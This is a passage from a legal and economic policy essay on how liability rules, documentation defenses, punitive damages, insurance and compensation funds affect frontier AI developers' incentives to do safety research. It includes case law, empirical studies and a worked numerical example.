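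The experiments apply only partly to AI developers. Viscusi's participants read short accounts rather than sitting through a trial, and the companies in those accounts had weighed money against deaths. Most published AI safety evaluations measure what a model can do and do not assign a monetary value to lives. The March assessment in the hospital's case is less provocative than Ivey's memo, but it would be much closer if the vice president had written that a two-month delay would cost $40 million and that expected hospital losses were only $30 million.

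### How judges treat formal compliance

Research on judges points the other way. *When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 study by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and four colleagues, examined how judges treated employers' antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and similar structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The study distinguished judges who merely mentioned such a structure from those who treated it as relevant and those who deferred to it, meaning they inferred fair treatment from its existence without examining whether it worked.

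Judges deferred to employers' compliance structures more often as the period went on. They were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required the judge to assess the organization itself. Edelman and her colleagues concluded that employers had helped define what counted as compliance, because judges gradually accepted structures that employers had designed.

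An AI developer might hope that its safety framework, review board and incident procedure will earn similar credit. The study applies most directly to suits over discriminatory hiring software, which involve the same body of law. It is weaker evidence about negligence suits over deaths or cyberattacks, where Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that judges defer less. Judges in employment cases also had a specific reason to credit procedures, because in 1998 the Supreme Court let employers use them as part of a defense to some harassment claims. American law has no comparable rule for AI developers.

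The two bodies of research are consistent because judges and jurors see different evidence at different times. A judge deciding whether a case should go to trial may read that the developer had a safety board and followed its procedures, which could help the developer. If the case continues, jurors may read the board's frank discussion of how many people a flaw would injure, which could hurt the developer. A difference in training may also matter. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges made fewer errors about risk than ordinary citizens and were less inclined to expect zero risk.

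No comparable experiment has shown jurors a frontier developer's safety report. A useful one would describe the same AI accident to three groups of jurors, giving one group no assessment, another a technical assessment, and the third an assessment that included the downsides of delay. It would then compare the groups' verdicts on carelessness and punitive damages.

### What lawyers do about written reports

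Companies can react to these risks before a verdict. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied how companies behave after cyberattacks in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to attacks, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers.

After an attack, a company often has an outside lawyer hire and direct the investigators, hoping that legal privilege will cover their work. According to interviews, lawyers then restricted how investigators communicated with the company's staff, told them not to recommend improvements in writing, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. Court decisions such as the one against Capital One made the lawyers more cautious. As a result, the people repairing a network might not get a full account of how the attackers got in.

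The study explains how fear of disclosure changes what companies write, but interviews cannot measure how often this happens or how many later attacks it causes. Its findings apply well to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where the developer investigates a security breach and expects lawsuits. They are less applicable to assessments before release, because the developer needs those to make its release decision and the EU AI Act and several state laws require some of them. A developer could still comply with a short, bland document and discuss the difficult issues only in meetings, which is one way a documentation defense could affect safety research.

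### Punitive damages and compliance with standards

Punitive damages require more than carelessness. In California the plaintiff must present clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. If an employee was responsible, the company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault, or authorized or approved the conduct.

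A record that names the vice president who approved the release helps prove that the company took the decision seriously, but it may also give the hospital the senior decision-maker it needs for punitive damages. Internal warnings that managers rejected also help plaintiffs. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, who sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

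Following a recognized standard usually helps a company defend against punitive damages, because a company that made an honest effort to meet the standard is unlikely to have consciously disregarded safety. Georgia courts have gone further and treated punitive damages as generally improper when a manufacturer has complied with the applicable safety regulations. But the protection tends to fail when the company knew of a specific danger the standard did not address.

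*Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Ford* (1995) shows the limit of the Georgia rule. People named Ford, not the carmaker, sued over a failed tire. The state's Court of Appeals held that compliance with safety standards does not prevent punitive damages if other evidence shows sufficiently culpable behavior.

*Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008) involved a baby who died when the seat in front of him collapsed backward in a crash. The seat met the federal strength standard, but the chairman of an internal safety team testified that the team had found the seats inadequate years earlier, and that the company had told him to retrieve and destroy the team's minutes. The jury awarded $98 million in punitive damages, of which Tennessee's highest court upheld about $13.4 million. The company's own research established that it knew the seats were inadequate, and the testimony about the minutes made its response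 look worse.

Tennessee changed its law in 2011. A defendant there now generally owes no punitive damages if it proves that it substantially complied with federal and state regulations that set specific standards for the activity and were meant to protect people like the plaintiff. This would do little for most AI developers today, because neither NIST's voluntary framework nor the state disclosure laws specify how safe a model must be. A developer could use its compliance as evidence of good faith, but an internal warning about the harm that occurred would be stronger evidence against it, unless it could show that it had acted on the warning or had a good reason not to.

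## Whether a documentation defense weakens safety research

One reason for a developer to pay for safety research is that preventing an accident also prevents a lawsuit. A documentation defense can weaken that reason if a company can win by showing that it took a list of known precautions, because discovering a new one would gain it nothing in court. Requiring the company to show that it searched for unknown dangers can instead strengthen the reason, because the company would have to do the research to keep its defense.

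The difference matters most for irreversible releases, because research done after publication cannot make the existing copies safer.

### What economists predict

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modeled people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one, because a court can take no more than they have. Under strict liability, the poorer such people are, the less they spend on precautions.

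Negligence gives people a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because proper care removes their liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. In Shavell's model, people whose assets are somewhat smaller than the possible harm still take full care under negligence, but those with very few assets take no more care than they would under strict liability.

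In the model, courts know how much care is right, but finding that out is one purpose of frontier AI safety research. Shavell took up this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), and Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Strict liability leads companies that can pay damages to do the right amount of research, because they bear the full cost of their ignorance. Under negligence, the result depends on whether courts examine only the precautions a company took or also its decision about whether to investigate the risk.

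Courts must also decide which knowledge to judge a company by. In *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*, Ben-Shahar examines the practice of judging a design by what people learned only after using it, as courts have done in asbestos cases. Ignorance would be a defense if courts considered only what the company actually knew. Counting later discoveries too gives the company a reason to look for dangers early, but it may then have to pay for some that no affordable research would have revealed.

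In a separate paper on recalls, Ben-Shahar finds that existing product liability law gives manufacturers too little reason to study products already in use. Severe liability after a recall can make them leave a dangerous product on the market longer. The problem is worse for an open-weight developer because it cannot recall the model, so a study after release may do little more than give plaintiffs evidence.

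Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein identified a different problem in *Torts and Innovation* (2008). When courts use custom as the benchmark for care, a company that copies conventional technology is safer from lawsuits than one that tries something new. An AI developer with a better but unfamiliar safeguard might have to justify departing from the usual method, while a competitor using the weaker method could point to the rest of the industry in its defense.

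### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 million. Research into a poorly understood danger and the resulting safeguards would cost $4 million and halve the chance of disaster. This would reduce expected harm by $5 million, $1 million more than the cost.

Whether the developer does the research depends on how much it saves in expected damages. The table compares four rules:

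| Rule | Developer can pay in full | Developer has $500 million | Developer has $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Defense based on a fixed checklist that omits the research | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Defense that requires the research | $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Ordinary negligence, if a court would find the omission careless half the time | $5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |

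A purely self-interested developer invests in the research only if doing so saves it more than the $4 million cost. Under strict liability, the solvent developer invests. With the checklist it does not, because once it has completed the list it owes nothing, whether or not it does the research. If the defense requires the research, skipping it exposes the developer to the full $10 million in expected damages, so it invests.

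The developer with $500 million can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, halving a 1 percent chance of losing everything saves an expected $2.5 million, which is too little to justify the research. Under the research-based defense, the research removes the whole 1 percent chance of liability and saves an expected $5 million, so the developer invests. In this example, developers with less than $800 million skip the research under strict liability, and those with less than $400 million, including the developer with $200 million, skip it under either rule.

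MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, qualifies this comparison. Shavell treated care as effort rather than spending. MacMinn finds that if care costs money, judgment-proof firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence. A company can no longer lose in court the money it has already spent on safety, but this makes little difference here. After spending $4 million, the developer with $500 million has $496 million left to lose, which raises its saving under strict liability from $2.5 million to $2.52 million.

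The research-based defense can also encourage too much research. If the research cost $8 million and prevented only $5 million of harm, a solvent developer would still pay for it to avoid $10 million in expected damages. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute a similar warning to Louis Kaplow and Shavell, who argued that negligence liability can make companies gather too much information. A court would therefore have to ask whether the missing research was worth doing, which is harder than checking whether a report exists.

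The defense also does not compensate anyone. Even after the research, a 0.5 percent chance of disaster remains, and if a disaster happened, the victims would bear the loss themselves.

### Weil's objection to checklists

Gabriel Weil argued against checklists in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, would have made developers liable if they failed to take certain precautions. Weil considered the precautions sensible but argued that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe, so a company could take every required precaution and still release a dangerous model. He wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check". He proposed strict liability, which gives developers a reason to look for precautions that legislators haven't thought of.

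Weil and Arnold (2025) extended the argument to safe harbors in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to a state advisory group. They wrote that protecting companies from lawsuits in return for transparency and outside verification would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce the incentive to take any measure the statute did not expressly require. They preferred to let companies offer their compliance as evidence of reasonable care, as negligence law already allows.

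One reply is that SB 1047 was more than a checklist. It required a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms, and a court could have read that phrase to require new research. Weil anticipated this reply and thought it would be extremely difficult to prove that a protocol fell short if nobody had yet thought of a better one.

Developers also have reasons other than lawsuits to do safety research. Customers avoid unreliable models, regulators ask questions, and some researchers will not work for a careless company. A checklist removes only the incentive that liability provides. That incentive matters most when a model endangers outsiders such as the hospital, because they are not customers and cannot negotiate for a safer model.

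Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability gives a developer no reason to make a disaster smaller if it would bankrupt the developer anyway, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil accepts that such risks are a problem and would add punitive damages and compulsory insurance to strict liability.

Weil's objection is persuasive against a fixed list, and more so against an immunity like the one in SB 3444, which would have let developers write their own list. It is much weaker against a defense that is available only if the company looked for dangers beyond the list.

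### Ball's case for certainty

Ball has the opposite worry, that unpredictable verdicts will slow AI development without making it much safer. Under negligence law, judges and juries with no particular expertise set the standards, in whatever order cases reach them. He fears that one bad ruling could disrupt the American AI industry while it competes with China. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the defendant with the most money. He suggests that if a startup built a careless agent on an Anthropic model, the victim's easiest target would be Anthropic.

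Ball also argues that liability for users' misuse would in practice amount to strict liability for publishing a model's weights. A developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a model it hosts, so a plaintiff can always argue that hosting would have been safer. Ball's conclusion goes too far, because a court could still find that the benefits of publication justified the added risk. But the prospect of liability might deter some useful releases.

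Ball's certification scheme avoids the worst feature of a fixed checklist because the private certifiers could change their standards. They would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw its legal protection. That protection would not cover recklessness or gross negligence. If the government revoked a certifier's license, every developer it had certified would lose protection, even those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers, but the disruption might also make officials hesitate to revoke a license.

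The scheme would spread a new precaution once a certifier had heard of it, but it does less to reward the company that discovers one. In the worked example, a certified developer would save nothing in damages by doing the $4 million of research unless its certifier already required that kind of research. A certifier could solve this by requiring the developers it certifies to run a research program whose results outsiders can check.

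Ball argues more broadly that providers of basic technologies have seldom had to pay for their customers' misuse. Nobody sues the telephone company over a fraudulent call, for example. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he observes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media all developed with limited exposure to injury claims. But several of these protections came with safeguards for the public. Companies that launch rockets need a federal license and usually liability insurance, and people injured by COVID vaccines can apply to a federal compensation program. AI developers also have more influence over misuse than telephone companies have over fraud, because they can train their models to refuse harmful requests.

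Uncertainty can also encourage care. In the table, a 50 percent chance that a court would call the omission careless is enough to make the solvent developer invest in the research. A company that knew the research was not required would not spend the $4 million.

### Ramakrishnan's warning about looking for danger

Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find. As in the hospital's case, records that prove care can also prove that managers knew of the risk. He finds this especially troubling for AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand the dangers is inside the companies that create them.

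Punitive damages based on a developer's own warnings can deter safety research, as the worked example shows. Suppose the developer is worth $10 billion and ordinary negligence law applies. If it skips the research, there is a 1 percent chance of disaster and, if disaster happens, a 50 percent chance that a jury finds it careless and awards $1 billion. Its expected damages are $5 million. If it does the research, the chance of disaster falls to 0.5 percent and the chance of losing the case to 10 percent. But if it loses, the jury, having read the company's own warnings, adds $2 billion in punitive damages. Expected damages are then 0.5 percent × 10 percent × $3 billion, or $1.5 million. The research saves $3.5 million in expected damages but costs $4 million, so the developer skips it.

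Ramakrishnan thinks switching to strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability could also make causation a bigger problem. Victims may be unable to prove which downloaded model an attacker used, which gives a developer a perverse reason to publish its model's weights. Strict liability would remove the deterrent that negligence provides, which is the greater chance that a jury will find publication careless.

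He also warns that after a catastrophe, a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take even greater risks to earn enough money to survive, since it would lose little more if it caused another disaster. A negligence rule reduces this temptation only partly.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They draw on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability and gives it a competitive advantage. Both accounts can be right, because records help a company that acts on what it finds but hurt one that finds a danger and releases the model unchanged. This could discourage safety research, since a company has to decide whether to look for dangers before it knows which position it will be in.

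Another benefit of negligence, according to Ramakrishnan, is that a company's lawyers can tell the chief executive that better testing might save the company from bankruptcy. That argument is weaker under strict liability, and people focused on the product may have more influence over the release. A documentation defense would strengthen the lawyers' position further, although they might use it to ask for better paperwork instead of better experiments.

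Lawsuits also produce information, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must investigate the company. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls in which private lawyers helped uncover defects. A checklist defense would cut much of this investigation short, because the parties would argue about whether the company had completed the list.

### Lessons from cybersecurity insurance

In theory, insurers could make up for the courts' weaknesses by studying AI risks, charging careful developers less and refusing to cover reckless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers tried this with cybersecurity for two decades and largely failed.

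Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so cyber insurers had little data. Attackers kept changing their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers mostly judged a company's security by questionnaires that missed important technical details, because more intrusive checks might have driven customers away. They based premiums mainly on a company's revenue and industry, so companies with better security often got no discount.

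Insurers also knew too little about which precautions worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurance tended to limit companies' liability without reducing the risk, and they expect many kinds of AI insurance to do the same. They favor mandatory reporting, like the kind California's SB 53 requires, because it would build up the missing data.

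Weil and Arnold had argued earlier that year that insurance probably would not work without liability. If a safe harbor protects a developer from paying for a harm, the developer's insurance premium will not reflect that harm. They see reporting and liability as complements, since better information about risks also makes lawsuits and contracts more accurate. This is compatible with most of what Schwarcz and Wolff found. Their evidence shows that insurers are poor substitutes for safety inspectors, but it is a weaker argument against liability for large developers that can pay for substantial harms themselves.

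A checklist can be useful when a fix already exists and companies neglect it, as in cybersecurity. Knake, quoted by the Harvard Gazette (2026), proposed protecting software companies that take basic steps, such as using the latest secure version of an open-source package, and holding the others liable. Mickens warned that this may be hard to do while the threats keep changing. For AI, a checklist could cover known precautions such as keeping model weights on well-protected servers, but not the detection of a dangerous ability that nobody has observed before.

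### Evidence on liability and innovation

No published study appears to have measured how liability, or protection from it, affects safety research at frontier AI developers. The closest evidence comes from manufacturing and medicine.

In a 1993 study, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared liability costs with research spending at American manufacturing firms. They estimated that liability, at its average cost, increased firms' research and development relative to sales by about 15 percent. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. Liability mainly affected work on products rather than production processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs.

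This is evidence against the idea that liability always suppresses research. But the study was observational, so other differences between industries could explain part of the result. It also counted all product research, including work that made products more attractive but no safer. And nobody knows whether a frontier developer's liability costs would be moderate or very high on the study's scale.

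In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in liability. Around 1990, the maker of a faulty jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of plastic for each implant. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the sales were tiny compared with the cost of defending lawsuits. Galasso and Luo found that after the change, implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patents on the kinds of plastic used in implants showed no significant decline.

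The study supports Ball's concern about suppliers of general-purpose technology. If an AI developer earned little from medical customers but faced huge claims over their products, it might stop serving them, and useful medical tools would disappear. But patents measure invention, not safety. The suppliers also had little control over how the implant maker designed its product, whereas a frontier developer decides how to train its model and whether to publish the weights.

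An earlier study by the same two economists found the opposite effect. When American states limited doctors' malpractice liability, inventors there patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where doctors faced the most claims. A plausible explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of injury, so their liability creates demand for such devices. Businesses that use AI might create similar demand for safer models, but only if they are liable for accidents and can tell which models are safer.

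Michael Frakes's 2013 study comes closest to testing what happens when the law sets the standard professionals must follow. Some American states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by national practice. Frakes compared how often doctors used various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after the switch. The gap between state and national rates shrank by 30 to 50 percent, but he found no evidence that patients' health changed.

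Frakes's result makes Weil's concern more credible because it shows that professionals move toward the conduct the law rewards, whether or not that conduct improves outcomes. A weak AI standard might therefore lead developers to behave more alike without making their models safer. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors were choosing among existing treatments, so the study does not show whether a legal standard would stop them from inventing new ones.

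Evidence from AI lawsuits mostly shows what developers argue. In its answer to the Raine family's complaint, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before release (quoted in Ramakrishnan). This shows that OpenAI expects testing to help in court, but not that the prospect of a lawsuit led it to test or that it would have tested less with a safe harbor.

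Researchers could learn more by comparing what developers publish about self-harm, the subject of many lawsuits since 2025, with what they publish about dangers that have not yet led to claims. If self-harm testing became more thorough while published results became vaguer, both the optimists and Ramakrishnan would be partly right. Access to internal research budgets would make the study much stronger, since a company can publish less while investigating more.

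### A duty to investigate

The simplest fix is to make safety research a condition of the defense. Two legal scholars proposed stronger versions in 1997, in response to companies that sold chemicals without studying their long-term effects. Ramakrishnan cites both for their explanation of why a company may prefer not to know its products' risks.

Margaret Berger argued that a company should be liable for failing to develop and disclose important information about a product's risks, even if the injured person could not prove that the product caused their illness. Wendy Wagner proposed a milder rule. If a manufacturer had not done minimal safety testing and its product could plausibly have caused the injury, the manufacturer would have to prove that the product did not cause it.

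Wagner's rule would suit the hospital's case. If a developer had never tested whether a retrained copy of its model could attack a network, it could not benefit from the lack of evidence about what the test would have found. Berger's rule is harder to justify here. Several developers may have skipped the test, but the criminals used only one model, so the other developers would pay for harm they did not cause.

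Either rule needs a definition of adequate research, and "minimal testing" could easily become another checklist. A better condition would require the developer to investigate the most serious uncertainties about the particular model, explain how it chose them and let an outside expert question the choice. The developer should not lose the defense just because a well-designed study found nothing. Otherwise companies would choose easy questions with predictable answers.

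### Extra damages and personal liability

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that wrongfully injures someone and does not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Another version would apply to a developer that had not hired competent, independent evaluators to investigate that kind of risk. Both would make ignorance more expensive for developers and leave ordinary compensation in place.

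Extra damages work only if the company can pay them. If a developer with $500 million caused $100 million in harm, a rule tripling its damages would cost it another $200 million. If it caused $1 billion in harm, tripling would add nothing, because the original damages would already exceed everything it had. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan therefore also considers making directors and senior officers personally liable if the company had no independent evaluators. Their savings would cover little of the victims' losses, but the people who approve a release would care about losing their own money.

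Ramakrishnan also considers penalties for a developer that omitted a safety precaution a comparable competitor was using, if the omission plausibly led to the catastrophe. This would help discoveries spread quickly and give the discoverer a reason to publish its method, since its rivals would then have to adopt it or accept more risk. He doubts that such changes can fully offset the incentive to avoid knowledge, which is another reason he wants regulation before release.

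Weil would use punitive damages differently, charging developers in smaller accidents for the risk of a catastrophe they could not pay for. Suppose the same flaw causes 20 minor break-ins for every $1 billion disaster. The developer with $200 million could not pay $800 million of the disaster's cost. A court could recover that shortfall by adding $40 million to the damages for each minor break-in. The developer's expected bill would then be $10 million, with $8 million from minor break-ins and $2 million from the disaster. Research that halved both risks would save $5 million, so even this developer would invest in it.

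The calculation depends on knowing how many minor accidents precede a disaster, and nobody has that figure for frontier AI. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a break-in that cost its victim $1 million could rarely support a $40 million penalty. Large penalties for minor accidents would also give developers a strong reason to conceal them, unless the penalties for failing to report were severe.

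### Defenses that expire

A legislature could also limit how long a defense lasts, so that a company couldn't defend a 2028 release with precautions from 2026. It might require developers to adopt a revised standard within a fixed period, or to renew their certification every year, which would go further than the yearly audits in Ball's proposal.

Expiry spreads existing knowledge better than it creates new knowledge. If the revised standard includes only precautions that others have discovered, a company can wait for them to pay for the research. It may even avoid research that could make the standard more expensive to meet. Combining expiry with a duty to investigate would reduce this problem, especially if the standard also protected a developer that replaced a listed precaution with one it could show was better.

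For published weights, expiry needs a clear date. A developer cannot update old copies, so it would make little sense to remove its defense because somebody invented a new training method two years after release. But the developer should lose the defense for any model it publishes after the deadline, and for continuing to distribute the old model once new research has shown it is dangerous.

### Protection from punitive damages only

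A narrower defense would protect a developer that investigated properly from punitive damages but still require it to compensate its victims. Connecticut and Texas already use this approach in their cybersecurity laws. This defense addresses Ramakrishnan's concern more directly than full immunity, because it removes the added punishment for having known about a danger.

In the example of the $10 billion developer, the research saved only $3.5 million because its records might lead to $2 billion in punitive damages. Without that risk, expected damages after the research would be $0.5 million instead of $1.5 million. The research would then save $4.5 million, and the developer would do it.

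The defense should not protect a company that discovers a serious danger and ignores it, since punitive damages exist for that kind of conduct. A workable condition would be that the developer responded reasonably to what it found. Juries would still have to judge the response, so developers could not be certain that the defense would succeed. Keeping the research out of evidence altogether would give them more certainty, but it would also hide any proof that managers had dismissed a warning.

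This defense does nothing for the developer with $200 million, which cannot pay even ordinary compensation.

### Insurance and a compensation fund

Compulsory insurance could give that developer a financial reason to do the research. A fair premium for a policy covering the full $1 billion would be about $10 million without the research and $5 million with it. The research would save $5 million in premiums and be worth its cost. In a 2005 article, Shavell examined insurance requirements and minimum asset requirements as ways to give potential injurers more to lose. Minimum asset requirements are less precise, because they would exclude small developers whose models were safe.

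Insurance rewards good safety research only if the insurer can recognize it. If the premium is the same regardless of the research's quality, the developer saves nothing by doing it well, and the policy also removes most of the developer's stake in avoiding the accident. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken the incentive to learn about a risk, because a company that stays ignorant can insure against unpleasant surprises. Experience with cybersecurity suggests that insurers will struggle to judge frontier models unless the law gives them incident reports and access to independent tests.

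Weil hopes an insurer would add a more cautious decision-maker to the release process. This is most useful when a release is irreversible, because the insurer can refuse coverage before the developer publishes the weights. But no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so a legislature would have to set a coverage limit below that amount and rely on other rules for losses above the limit.

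A compensation fund would pay victims who get nothing when a developer's defense succeeds. Developers that qualified for protection would contribute to the fund, and victims could claim without proving carelessness. Ball cites estimates that about 85 percent of the money in the federal vaccine injury program reaches victims, compared with roughly half of what defendants pay in ordinary injury cases. But vaccine claims are easier to administer because officials know who received which vaccine. A hospital may be unable to show which model its attackers used, so an AI fund would have to pay for some injuries without identifying the developer responsible.

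The contributions would also affect research. A flat fee would compensate victims but give developers no reason to make their next models safer. A fee that fell when independent tests showed lower risk would give them one, as long as the tests measured the danger well enough to justify the discount.
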